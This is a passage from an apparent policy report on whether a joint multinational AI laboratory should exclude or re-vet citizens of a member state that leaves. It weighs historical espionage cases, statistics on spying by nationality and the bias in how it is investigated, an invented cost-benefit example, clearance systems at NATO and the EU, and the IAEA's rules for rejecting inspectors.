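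In one of the committee's cases, Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer employed as a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the American military at a librarians' conference in 1973. The two exchanged unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered money for specific secret ones. He left the country after a quiet protest. A UN post helped in such work because the UN identity card did not show the holder's nationality and Secretariat staff were not subject to the travel limits on Soviet diplomats.

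American intelligence agencies prepared the report, which does not disclose the evidence for its estimate of a quarter. They had reason to make the threat look large, since Washington was about to act on it. The report's description of the system is easier to believe than the estimate, because it fits what came out in the Yakimetz case. But his break with Moscow showed that this control could fail.

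In March 1986 the United States ordered the Soviet Union to cut its UN mission from 275 people to 170, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order was part of a broad programme against espionage (*Order for Soviet U.N. Staff Cut Long Planned, U.S. Says*). It applied to diplomats, whose numbers the host state could limit, and left Secretariat staff in their jobs. Congress did extend the travel limits to Secretariat staff from the Soviet bloc, so the host restricted where some staff could travel based on their nationality, but did not decide who could work for the UN.

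An affiliation rule works well against this kind of spying. The Soviet officers were seconded by their government, depended on it for their pay and careers, and would have lost their cover if the United Nations had refused seconded staff and recruited individuals directly.

### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

A government can misuse the staff it lends to an organisation without being the organisation's adversary. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid, and Iraq often accused them of spying for Washington. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for purposes beyond the search for weapons.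 Scott Ritter, an American who had led some of the inspections, made similar accusations.

The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. Its replacement, UNMOVIC, employed and paid inspectors as UN staff.

The episode is a warning to joint laboratories about the members that remain. If a laboratory sends home only the departed member's seconded staff, a government that stayed could still use its own staff to collect information on the other members.

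### How the cases compare

| Case | Citizenship | Motive | Timing | Missed warning | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | German, then British | Communist belief | Began while the Soviet Union was neutral or an ally, and continued after the break | German report of 1934 and doubts inside MI5 | Decoded telegrams, then confession |
| Hall | American | Fear of an American monopoly | During the alliance | None well documented | Decoded telegrams, but no charge |
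| Greenglass | American | Communist sympathy and family ties | During the alliance | Communist relatives | Confession of his courier |
| Nunn May | British | Communist belief | During the alliance | His politics | Soviet defector |
| Khan | Pakistani | Loyalty to Pakistan | No break with the Netherlands | A colleague's reports and his own curiosity | Suspicion in 1975, confirmed after he had left |
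| Soviet officials at the UN | Soviet | Government orders | Throughout the Cold War | Their secondment was no secret | Counter-intelligence and protests |
| Americans at UNSCOM | American | Government orders | No break with the UN | Iraqi complaints | Press reports and a former inspector |

The four atomic spies of the 1940s all began spying before the Soviet Union became an adversary of the countries they worked for. Removing every suspect person from the project when the alliance ended would have kept Fuchs away from later work on the hydrogen bomb, but he had already handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. Likewise, if an AI laboratory removed suspect staff when a member withdrew, it would be too late to protect code they had been copying for years. Access limits like those the F-35 programme set for staff on loan work both before and after a break.

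None of the seven cases began with a hostile government threatening someone's relatives, the danger vetting officers would see in the engineer. This is only weak reassurance, because most of these people acted from conviction or under orders, so their governments had no need to threaten anyone. A person who gives in to threats also has good reason to hide it.

### The spies who are missing

Only known spies can appear in such a table, so Hall and Broda would have counted as loyal staff in one drawn up in 1955. Fuchs is in it because codebreakers happened to read telegrams about him and he then chose to confess. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s. MI5 suspected Broda, followed him and opened his letters, but never caught him. About 70 years later, *The spy who started the Cold War*, published by History News Network,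 reported that the KGB had regarded him as its "main source" of British atomic secrets.

Which spies are caught also depends on whom investigators choose to examine. After 1950 MI5 paid particular attention to scientists with foreign backgrounds or left-wing friends, so it was more likely to catch a spy with a German accent than one from an old English family. The wife of one foreign-born scientist said she was secretly pleased when Burgess, Maclean and Philby, who came from the British establishment, turned out to be spies too.

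The Senate committee's figure of a quarter is the only one here that looks like a rate. It describes officials a government had selected for their posts, so it cannot be applied to engineers a laboratory recruits itself. Larger counts of convicted spies and the prosecutions for theft from AI companies also include only people who were caught.

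## What statistics say about nationality and insider risk

The main statistical studies cover far more spies than the few famous cases, but they don't count the colleagues who had the same access and took nothing. One study compares the spies with the general population instead.

### Americans who spied

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, an office of the US Defense Department, has collected public information on American spies for three decades. Its fourth report on them, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 US citizens. Most were convicted of espionage or a related offence. The others defected, died or accepted a lesser charge, but left clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

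Of those who began spying in the 1980s, 16 per cent were naturalised Americans, compared with 34 per cent of the 67 who began from 1990 onwards. Divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause, also rose as a motive from 24 to 45 per cent.

This supports concern about foreign origins less than it first appears to, because two-thirds of the recent group were born in the United States, as were 13 of the 30 with divided loyalties. Prosecutors also changed what they charged. After 2001 they charged twice as many people as in any earlier decade with acting as unregistered agents of a foreign power. That offence need not involve secrets, and some foreign governments used such agents to watch immigrant communities in America. Naturalised citizens may be more likely to face the charge, so part of the rise may come from a wider definition of spying.

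The report also bears on the engineer whose mother lives in the departed member's capital. Seven of the 68 people who began before 1980 had coercion among their motives, but it was not the main motive of anyone who began later. Herbig links the decline partly to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail harder, and partly to the fall of the Berlin Wall, after which Communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped behind it. The second explanation offers little reassurance about the engineer, whose mother is in much the same position as those relatives were. Still, six in ten of the recent group volunteered, as Fuchs and Khan did.

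None of this gives a rate, because the database covers only American citizens and the report does not compare them with the far larger number of colleagues who kept their secrets.

European figures have the same limit. The Swedish Defence Research Agency counted 70 people convicted of spying in 20 countries from 2008 to 2024, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. A researcher quoted in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* called these cases "only the tip of the iceberg". Russia was behind two-thirds of the known cases and China behind six. Many took place around the Baltic, especially in Estonia, which may have more spies or may be better at convicting them.

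### Counting spies by place of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) comes closer to giving a rate. Nowrasteh directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more open immigration. He identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States.

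His definition of a spy is very broad. More than half of the people he counts, 815, had broken arms export laws, and 281 of those were supplying people in Mexico, probably drug cartels or other criminals. Without the arms cases there are 670 spies, 56 per cent of them born abroad. He estimated the yearly chance that someone was an identified spy by dividing the number of residents and temporary visitors from each country by the number of spies.

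| Born in | Identified spies | Yearly chance of being one | The same, without arms cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 1 in 919,000 |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 168,000 |

By this measure, someone born in China was about 32 times as likely as someone born in America to be an identified spy, or 42 times without the arms cases. Neither ratio applies to a laboratory, because the population figures include children, pensioners and tourists, who have no secrets to take. If people born in China are more common in engineering than in the general population, part of the gap reflects their jobs. For government secrets, the ratios may be too low, since relatively few people born in China can have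 held American clearances.

The absolute rates are no more useful to an employer. At the Chinese rate, a group of sixty people would produce one identified spy about every 6,700 years, but that figure doesn't measure the risk among sixty engineers with access to a valuable model.

The birthplaces of people who spied for China are more informative, because comparing them does not require knowing how many people had access. Of these 276 people, 171 were born in China, 65 in the United States, 20 in Taiwan and 20 elsewhere. A ban on people born in China would have missed 105 of them, or 38 per cent. A ban on Chinese citizens would have missed more, since some of the 171 had presumably become American citizens.

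Nowrasteh also expects that if the United States kept Chinese immigrants out, China would recruit more people from other countries or rely more on hacking. If a laboratory removed a departed member's citizens, that member could do the same, in which case the removal would prevent fewer leaks than those citizens would have caused.

### When investigators look harder at one group

Suppose two groups of 1,000 employees each include ten thieves. Investigators examine half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, and they catch every thief they examine. On average, they will record five thieves in the first group and 0.5 in the second, a tenfold difference even though the groups are equally honest.

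The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in the United States. The South China Morning Post reported in *US espionage prosecutions 'discriminatory' against Chinese and Asian defendants* that people of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of the defendants before 2009 and more than half from 2009 to 2016. The figures come from the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. MIT Technology Review reports that the committee's analysis used court filings and official press releases for all prosecutions under the act from 1996 to 2020.

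Chinese spying may well have grown over those years, but the government was also looking for it much harder. In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese government theft of information and technology, and that it opened a new case about every 12 hours. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) still cited these numbers as evidence of the threat, but they also reflect the government's effort to find cases.

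The best-known part of that effort was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to find and prosecute Chinese espionage. The Department of Justice (2021) introduced it by stating that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This figure is the share of prosecutions that involve China. An employer would need the share of Chinese employees who steal, which could be tiny even if every prosecution involved China. Wu (2021), a retired adviser at the US Census Bureau who built a database of these prosecutions, called the official data misleading.

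Prosecutors eventually charged 148 people under the programme, according to *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024). Nowrasteh examined 30 who had been on American soil and were charged by the end of 2019. Of these, 26 were born in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Only 12 of the 30 faced economic espionage or trade-secret theft as their main charge. The others' charges ranged from smuggling to filing a false tax return.

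Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with not disclosing enough about his ties to China in grant applications. A court dismissed all the charges in January 2022. A month later, the Justice Department stopped using the name "China Initiative" for the programme behind the case, but it kept bringing similar cases, as the law firm Dechert found in *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023).

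Case outcomes give some indication of how strong the evidence was. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, studied 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. He estimated that as many as one in five of the Asian Americans accused of spying may have been innocent, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. He cautioned that people who were not convicted of espionage may still be guilty of it, and that people of Asian descent may have committed more of these crimes.

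*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises similar results. Defendants with Chinese names faced harsher indictments, but they were 13.2 per cent more likely than others to win a dismissal or acquittal. If prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone, cases would probably have failed about equally often in both groups. The gap suggests that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against defendants with Chinese names, though they may also have dropped some sound cases to avoid revealing secrets in court.

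American citizenship made no significant difference to how prosecutors treated defendants of Chinese origin. Suspicion of China had spread to people whose only tie to it was ancestry. If a laboratory removed the nationals of a member state that had left the project, suspicion might also spread to colleagues from other states whose parents came from that country.

Uneven enforcement also keeps some spies out of the statistics. Nowrasteh notes that the United States seldom prosecuted Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although the government claims there was a good deal of it. A joint laboratory would probably be slow to look for leaks to members that had stayed, so its records would overstate the share of leaks that went to the member that left.

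### What suspicion costs

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely than others to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. But the researchers also tracked changes of address in published papers, and found that a growing number of such scientists were moving from the United States to China.

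Suspicion is only one possible reason for that. Nowrasteh also reports that a rising share of Chinese students return home, which he attributes partly to money from the Chinese government and partly to better prospects in China. A Committee of 100 survey from April 2023, listed by the Brennan Center, found that nearly three in four Chinese Americans had experienced racial discrimination in the previous 12 months. The survey result covers racial discrimination in general, so it does not isolate the effect of security investigations.

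Averages may matter less here than the loss of a few exceptional people. Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1939 and helped to design American rockets. During the Cold War he lost his security clearances after officials accused him, on flimsy evidence, of being a communist. The government held him under house arrest for five years and then exchanged him for captured American pilots. He went on to help lead China's missile and nuclear weapons programmes. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who knew him, called the government's treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Writers choose the story because it ended so badly, so it is weak evidence of how often exclusion backfires, but it shows how much a country can lose when it excludes one person.

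Nowrasteh tried to weigh costs of this kind against the benefits for a whole country. He estimated that ending Chinese travel and immigration, and cancelling the visas of Chinese students and skilled workers, would cost the American economy 48.8 billion dollars in the first year. To break even, the ban would have to stop 195 commercial spies a year, but in 2019 the authorities identified only seven who were born in China. A laboratory has far fewer people to lose and may have far more to protect, so it has to redo the calculation with its own numbers.

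### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has 1,000 staff, of whom 60 are citizens of a member country that has just left the project. Over the period that concerns the managers, each of the 60 has a 10 in 1,000 chance of leaking, and each of the other 940 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of leaks is 0.60 from the 60 and 0.94 from the 940, or 1.54 in total.

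If the managers remove all 60, they prevent 39 per cent of the expected leaks and lose about 59 people who would never have leaked. They could instead check the 60 individually. Suppose the check catches half of those who would leak and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The check would then prevent an expected 0.30 leaks and remove about three harmless people.

Nothing obliges them to check only the 60. The table adds two policies that examine everyone else as well.

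| Policy | Leaks prevented | Share of all leaks | Harmless people removed | Harmless people removed per leak prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 60 | 0.60 | 39% | 59 | 99 |
| Check the 60 | 0.30 | 19% | 3 | 10 |
| Check all 1,000 | 0.77 | 50% | 50 | 65 |
| Remove the 60 and check the other 940 | 1.07 | 69% | 106 | 99 |

Checking all 1,000 people prevents more leaks than removing the 60, and fewer harmless people lose their jobs. Even if each of the 60 is ten times as likely to leak as each of the other 940, most of the expected leaks come from the 940 because there are so many more of them.

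### When each policy wins

The choice depends on how much worse a leak is than the loss of a harmless employee. Let L be the damage from one leak and H the damage from losing one harmless employee. Checking the 60 is worth 0.30L minus 2.97H, so it beats doing nothing once L is more than about 10 times H. Removing the 60 is worth 0.60L minus 59.4H, so it beats checking them only when L is more than about 188 times H.

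If replacing a good engineer costs a million dollars in recruitment and delay, those thresholds are about 10 million and 188 million dollars per leak. In Nowrasteh's figures for trade secret theft, the average court award was under 5 million dollars, too little to justify even the check. The largest was 250 million, at which the best policy in the table is the harshest one, where the managers remove the 60 and check everybody else. On these assumptions, a laboratory that thought its best model was worth billions would have a serious argument for exclusion.

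Estimates of damage are weak. For government secrets, Nowrasteh took the highest sum any American spy is known to have received and rounded it up to 10 million dollars. Payment is a poor guide to damage, since 68 per cent of the recent spies in Herbig's report received none, and a government can get very valuable secrets without paying for them.

The relative risk of the 60 matters just as much as the damage:

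| Chance of leaking among the 60 | Share of leaks prevented by removing them | Harmless people removed per leak prevented | Removal beats a check when a leak costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, the same as everyone else | 6% | 999 | 1,900 times the loss of a person |
| 10 in 1,000 | 39% | 99 | 188 times |
| 50 in 1,000 | 76% | 19 | 36 times |

Where a leak goes can also change the result. If a leak to the departed member does five times as much harm as any other, and all leaks by the 60 go to that member, removing the 60 prevents 76 per cent of the expected damage but still only 39 per cent of the leaks.

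A worse check strengthens the case for removal. If the check catches only a tenth of leakers, removal becomes the better option once a leak does 105 times as much harm as losing a person, instead of 188 times. A check that flags leakers no more often than honest people is useless, because it amounts to dismissing some of the 60 at random.

Other changes favour keeping people. If removals anger or frighten the remaining 940 enough to raise their chance of leaking from 1 to about 1.6 in 1,000, the whole benefit disappears. People who leave also keep what they remember, as the Turkish pilots did. If half of the would-be leakers pass on secrets after leaving, removal and checks both become half as effective, and a leak has to do twice as much damage to justify either.

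Limits on access, by contrast, reduce the harm any one person can do, whatever their nationality. If they halve the damage from every leak, the benefit equals that of preventing 0.77 leaks, which is more than the laboratory would gain by removing the 60. They may slow everyone's work, but they don't require anyone to lose a job.

A laboratory could estimate one of these inputs, the cost of replacing an engineer, from its own hiring records. Nobody has measured how often a departed member's citizens would leak from a joint AI laboratory, or how their colleagues would react to a purge, because no such laboratory has lost a member. The tenfold difference in the example is no larger than the difference that uneven investigation produced between two equally honest groups. A check's accuracy is hard to measure even in an ordinary workplace, because an employer that clears a careful spy may never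 find out.

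## Security clearances issued by member states

Vetting sixty engineers takes investigators, and most multinational bodies have none. NATO and the European Union ask each person's own government to do the vetting, and rely on its answer. But if a member state becomes an adversary, its citizens on the project will have been vetted by the same government their colleagues now fear.

### How an official gets access to secrets

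Under a treaty among NATO's members on protecting the alliance's secrets (English text in Suomen säädöskokoelma, Finland's statute book), each state must clear its own nationals before they start work that may involve information classified as confidential or above. NATO's binding *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) supplements the alliance's general security policy.

The EU's procedure is similar. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) sets out the steps for the Council's own staff.

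| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Council's secretariat sends the person's questionnaire to the security authority of their home state | The Council |
| Investigation | Investigators check identity, citizenship and police and security records, and for top secret also finances, education, jobs and military service | The home state |
| Result | The authority gives an assurance that it knows of nothing adverse, or declines to | The home state |
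| Authorisation | The secretariat grants access up to a stated level and date | The Council, if the home state has given its assurance |
| Briefing | The person learns the security rules and accepts them in writing | The Council |
| Renewal | A new investigation takes place within five years for top secret and ten for lower levels | The home state |
| Withdrawal | The home state takes back its assurance, or the secretariat suspends access on its own information | Either |

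For access to secret information, the first investigation covers at least the last five years of a person's life. For top secret, it covers ten, or seven if investigators also hold interviews. They look for crimes, lies, drug use, contact with spies, and anything that could expose the person to pressure. The rules' examples of such exposure are a non-EU nationality and relatives whom a foreign intelligence service could reach. The engineer's mother would count under this test, but only as one fact in an overall assessment.

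The home state sends its conclusion on a standard form and keeps the file. The Council's secretariat may ask for clarification, but how much it receives depends on national law. General Groves was in a similar position in 1943, when he accepted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs. People on loan from a government must provide a clearance certificate before they start. Even guards and couriers need a clearance or a similar check.

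A person with a clearance may read a document only if they need it for their work. This limit applies equally to citizens of every member state.

NATO and the EU have different rules for when a home state no longer vouches for a staff member. *Wrongful withdrawal of security clearance does not invalidate termination of NATO appointment*, a note from the Belgian law firm Elegis, explains that NATO must end a person's appointment if their state withdraws the clearance or fails to renew it. In January 2014 NATO's Appeals Board held that the dismissal remains lawful even if the state later restores the clearance. The lawyers, who include Van Achter, thought the only remedy was to apply for reinstatement. At the Council of the EU, the person may ask for a hearing. If the home state confirms its adverse information, they lose their access to classified information and any post that could give them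 such access, but the rule does not require the Council to dismiss them.

Euratom has had its own secrecy rules since the 1950s. Its treaty protects knowledge from its research programme whose disclosure could harm a member's defence interests, and a 1958 regulation created four grades of secrecy for that knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets the rules on EU classified information for the Commission's staff. Staff must consent in writing to vetting, and anyone who refuses cannot hold a post that involves information classified as confidential or above.

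### When the issuing state becomes the adversary

The Council's rules on clearances contain no procedure for a state that leaves. Suppose the engineer in the five-state example got his clearance from the member that has just turned hostile. His certificate records what its officials found some years ago. It may still be accurate, but the laboratory cannot check, because his police, tax and military records are all in his home country. The other members will know something about him if he has lived or worked in one of them, but if he came straight from home last year, they may have only his visa application.

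The government that holds his vetting file could also use it to put pressure on him. Vetting looks for anything that could be used against someone, such as debts, drinking or a brother in trouble with the police. When his clearance came up for renewal, he would have to complete a new questionnaire and let the laboratory send it to the same office. Under a rule like the Commission's, he would lose his access if he refused.

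The departed member could also continue to revoke clearances. If the laboratory had copied NATO's rule, that member could force it to dismiss any of the member's citizens by revoking their clearances. The member would have every reason to target those who had refused to spy for it and spare those who had agreed. The laboratory's treaty should therefore end a member's power over clearances on the day it gives notice of withdrawal or the others suspend it.

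### Herman Simm

Herman Simm spied for Russia from 1995 until Estonian police arrested him in September 2008. He worked at Estonia's defence ministry, and from June 2004 to November 2006 he was the country's national security authority. According to the *Annual Review 2008* of the Security Police of the Republic of Estonia, this post made him responsible for issuing the certificates that gave Estonian officials access to NATO and EU secrets.

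The records that might have exposed Simm were missing. He had been a police officer in Soviet Estonia and a KGB informant from 1985 to 1991. When the KGB closed its Estonian branch, it left no lists of its officers or agents, though some survived in Latvia and Lithuania. The Security Police later compiled lists from indirect evidence but does not expect them ever to be complete. In 1995 it had ten days to check Simm for his job at the ministry, and it found no reason to refuse him. Anyone investigating a departed member's citizens would face a similar gap, because a hostile government would hold the most revealing records.

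Later checks missed him too. Jüri Pihl, the interior minister, said that Simm had passed "very serious checks" in the first half of 2007 and that NATO partners had also examined him exhaustively because of his role (Withers, 2008, *Simm had security clearance in 2007*). By then Simm had been spying for about twelve years. His half a dozen properties, expensive paintings and frequent holidays had not prompted the authorities to ask questions (Lobjakas, 2009, *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*).

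Simm claimed that Russian intelligence had blackmailed him. The Security Police instead attributed his treason to money, a wish for recognition and resentment at losing his post as head of the national police. If Simm was telling the truth, the Russians may have threatened to expose the past that Estonia could not look up.

Investigators established that Simm had collected 386 classified documents and 2,908 internal papers for the Russians. Of the classified documents, 362 came from foreign states and international organisations. Raivo Aeg, the head of the Security Police, said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe", but his agency had repeatedly cleared Simm, so he had reason to play down the harm. Spiegel Online's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* describes a classified 141-page NATO report that ranked Simm as the most damaging spy in the alliance's history.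 A court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison, and another decided to release him on parole in December 2019 (Associated Press, 2019).

Simm's position also cast doubt on the clearances he had issued. *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians*, in Maclean's, mentioned an investigation into the people who had received them. Estonia remained a loyal ally and could review his decisions itself, whereas a laboratory could not ask a hostile former member to do the same. Lobjakas also expected the affair to strengthen a suspicion among NATO's older members that the newer ones could not be fully trusted, so it may also have harmed Estonians who had done nothing wrong.

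### The Turkish officers whom Ankara disowned

Three years before the Pentagon removed Turkish staff from the F-35 programme, the Turkish government recalled many of its officers from NATO. It had survived an attempted coup in July 2016 and blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. On 27 September it ordered 149 military envoys in four European countries to return home within three days, according to a classified dispatch described in *Turkey Purges NATO Military Envoys after Failed Coup* (Emmott, 2016). A Turkish official at NATO told Emmott that Turkey had dismissed about 400 envoys in all. *Turkey's purged officers stuck in limbo* (Schultz, 2017) reported that by the following summer, more than two-thirds of the roughly 900 Turkish officers serving NATO were on lists of suspects.

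One officer told WSHU (2016), an American public radio station, that two orders had arrived a few days apart. The first ended the postings of 221 people. The second added more people and notified them that they were under investigation, without giving any charges. He and his colleagues wanted to go back and defend themselves until they heard that the authorities had arrested 17 who had gone back.

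Turkey cancelled the passports and pension rights of some who stayed abroad and blocked their bank accounts. Police stopped relatives from leaving the country and imprisoned some of them, according to farewell letters that Emmott saw. A security officer would fear the same measures in the engineer's case. Turkey seems to have used these measures to punish people and force them home, and none of these accounts describes an attempt to extract NATO secrets. But they show that a government can quickly take such measures against staff abroad, even while it remains a member.

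NATO could do little to keep the officers, since they belonged to Turkey's armed forces. Its military headquarters in Belgium let the purged families stay in their homes on the base until replacements loyal to the government made life there uncomfortable. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said each host country would decide on asylum for itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Turkish officers sought asylum in Nato countries after failed coup*. DW's *Turkish officers 'seeking asylum' in Germany* (2017) reports that about 40 soldiers had applied in Germany by January 2017. Germany and Norway granted asylum, but a year after the coup attempt officers in Belgium and the United States were still waiting.

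The alliance also lost experienced people. General Curtis Scaparrotti, its military commander in Europe, said the number of Turkish officers had fallen by around half, which had put "an extra load on our remaining people", DW reported. By then, new people had filled about half of the posts.

These reports contain no evidence that any of the officers had betrayed NATO. If the alliance had treated the Turkish government's distrust as proof that they were unreliable, it would have been judging them by a domestic political dispute. The government's hostility did not prove that they were safe either, since an officer whose wife is in prison may be easier to coerce, and an intelligence service could send an agent posing as a refugee. A laboratory that wanted to keep such people would need to vet them without their government's help and offer them its own contracts.

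### Britain and Galileo

Britain lost its place in Galileo's secure service without anyone accusing it of disloyalty. The service is an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, and a country outside the EU needs a special agreement to use it. British firms had helped build the satellites, but after the referendum the EU shut them out of the most sensitive contracts and moved a back-up security centre from southern England to Spain. In late 2018 the British government said its armed forces would not rely on Galileo.

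When Britain left the EU, the legal standing of its vetting changed, although the vetting was no less thorough. Under the Council of the European Union's rules, a firm can receive a classified contract only if its country is a member or has an arrangement with the EU on protecting secrets. Britain signed such an agreement at the end of 2020, but it did not restore access to the secure service. A joint laboratory could offer a similar agreement to a member that left on good terms, so that the former member continued to answer questions about its citizens. If the former member were hostile, the laboratory would have to manage without those answers.

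### Organisations that do not use clearances

CERN has little need for security clearances because its Convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory could do without them in the same way only for research that it was willing to publish.

The IAEA holds secrets, including details of how states enrich uranium, but its Statute does not require staff to have a security clearance from their home state. It relies instead on a duty of confidentiality that binds all staff, though this duty gives the agency no information about who is likely to breach it. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, adds to this duty. Its standard text requires the agency to have strict rules for handling confidential information, including terms in staff contracts and a procedure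 for breaches, and requires the agency's Board of Governors to approve and review those rules.

States that admit inspectors can protect themselves by refusing individuals. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state can reject a proposed inspector or withdraw its consent later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hold up inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

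States can reject inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a right that exists to protect their secrets. In September 2023, Iran used it to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country. They included experts on uranium enrichment and were the people best able to understand what Iran was doing. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed this but said it seriously damaged the agency's work. Iran presented this as a response to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

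Iran has kept all inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. In a report on 13 November, the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards renewed access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran had declined even to discuss this under present security conditions (APA (2026), *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*).

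The four Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media, says that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, replied that they were blaming the victim. Iran also complained about an American reward for information on its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). That complaint has some basis, since the press reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UNSCOM inspectors in Iraq. But it doesn't justify excluding all inspectors, because Iran could still have objected to individual ones. In the quarter before the November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

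Members of a joint AI laboratory might well ask for a similar veto over the staff who audit their work or handle their secrets. A member planning to leave could then remove the auditors who understood it best. The founders could limit each member to a few objections a year and let the laboratory's council overrule any that lacked evidence.

### Who else could do the vetting

The host state is the obvious choice to take over the vetting. The Council of the European Union's rules let a national authority investigate foreigners if its own law permits. The host has police and tax records on everyone who lives there, and can interview their neighbours. If the engineer moved there six years ago, the host could check the full five years required for access to secret information, but only six of the ten required for top secret. It would learn little about his family and their circumstances.

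Re-vetting by the host also creates a political problem. One government would control both the engineer's residence permit and his clearance, and could end his career at the laboratory without any other member's agreement. The American investigations at the United Nations caused resentment even though they covered only American citizens, whereas the host here would be judging the citizens of other members.

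Several members could each search their own records and leave the decision to a joint panel. In the earlier example, a check on the sixty citizens of the departed member caught half of those who would leak and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. Suppose a second member ran an equally good check and the laboratory removed anyone flagged by either. If the two checks were independent, together they would catch three-quarters of the leakers. The expected number of leaks prevented would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, but the number of harmless people removed would also rise, from about three to about six.

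But two governments that read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. Simm passed Estonia's checks and, if Pihl was right, those of NATO's partners. Governments are also reluctant to share what they know. Lobjakas notes that the countries with the largest intelligence services carefully filter what they give to NATO. If every remaining member could block a clearance, the engineer would need approval from four governments instead of one.

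If the laboratory had its own security service, that service would answer to no single government. Hammarskjöld thought the United Nations could not have an investigating agency, and a laboratory's service could not search police files or tap telephones either. It could interview staff, review their finances with their consent and look into unusual downloads, so it would know more than any government about how people behaved at work. The Council's secretariat already has a modest version of this power, since it can suspend access and order an inquiry into a suspected leak. Given Simm's career, the laboratory should expect a hostile state to try hard to recruit whoever ran such a service, and it should not let any one person grant a clearance alone.

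Timing probably matters more than the choice between these bodies. While the members are on good terms, a second state can ask the engineer's home country for records and speak to his former employers. The laboratory could require this check for everyone in its most sensitive posts and keep only the conclusions, because a thief could use the intimate details for blackmail. If a member later left, the laboratory would at least have evidence from more than one government.

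The laboratory would still have to recheck that member's citizens. The EU's rules offer a useful precedent for the interim: a national authority that has not finished a renewal in time may extend the old clearance by up to 12 months, after which the person moves to duties that need no clearance. The laboratory could set a similar limit and confine the engineer to the systems he needed while the host and one other member completed the check. If he had arrived only a year before the break, they might find too little to clear him for top secret work, however honest he was. He would then have to move to less sensitive work, because only his former government could supply the missing records.

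## Courts and regulators on nationality bans and individual assessment

Before a laboratory rechecks or dismisses the citizens of a departed member, it needs to know whether it may lawfully single them out. Courts let governments treat people differently by citizenship in many situations, and immigration law depends on this, but they are much stricter about differences in treatment based on ancestry or birthplace.

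### Citizenship and national origin

In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar, gave Qatari residents 14 days to leave and barred other Qataris from entering. Qatar sued under the international convention against racial discrimination, which has 182 parties and forbids distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Qatar argued that "national origin" included a person's current citizenship.

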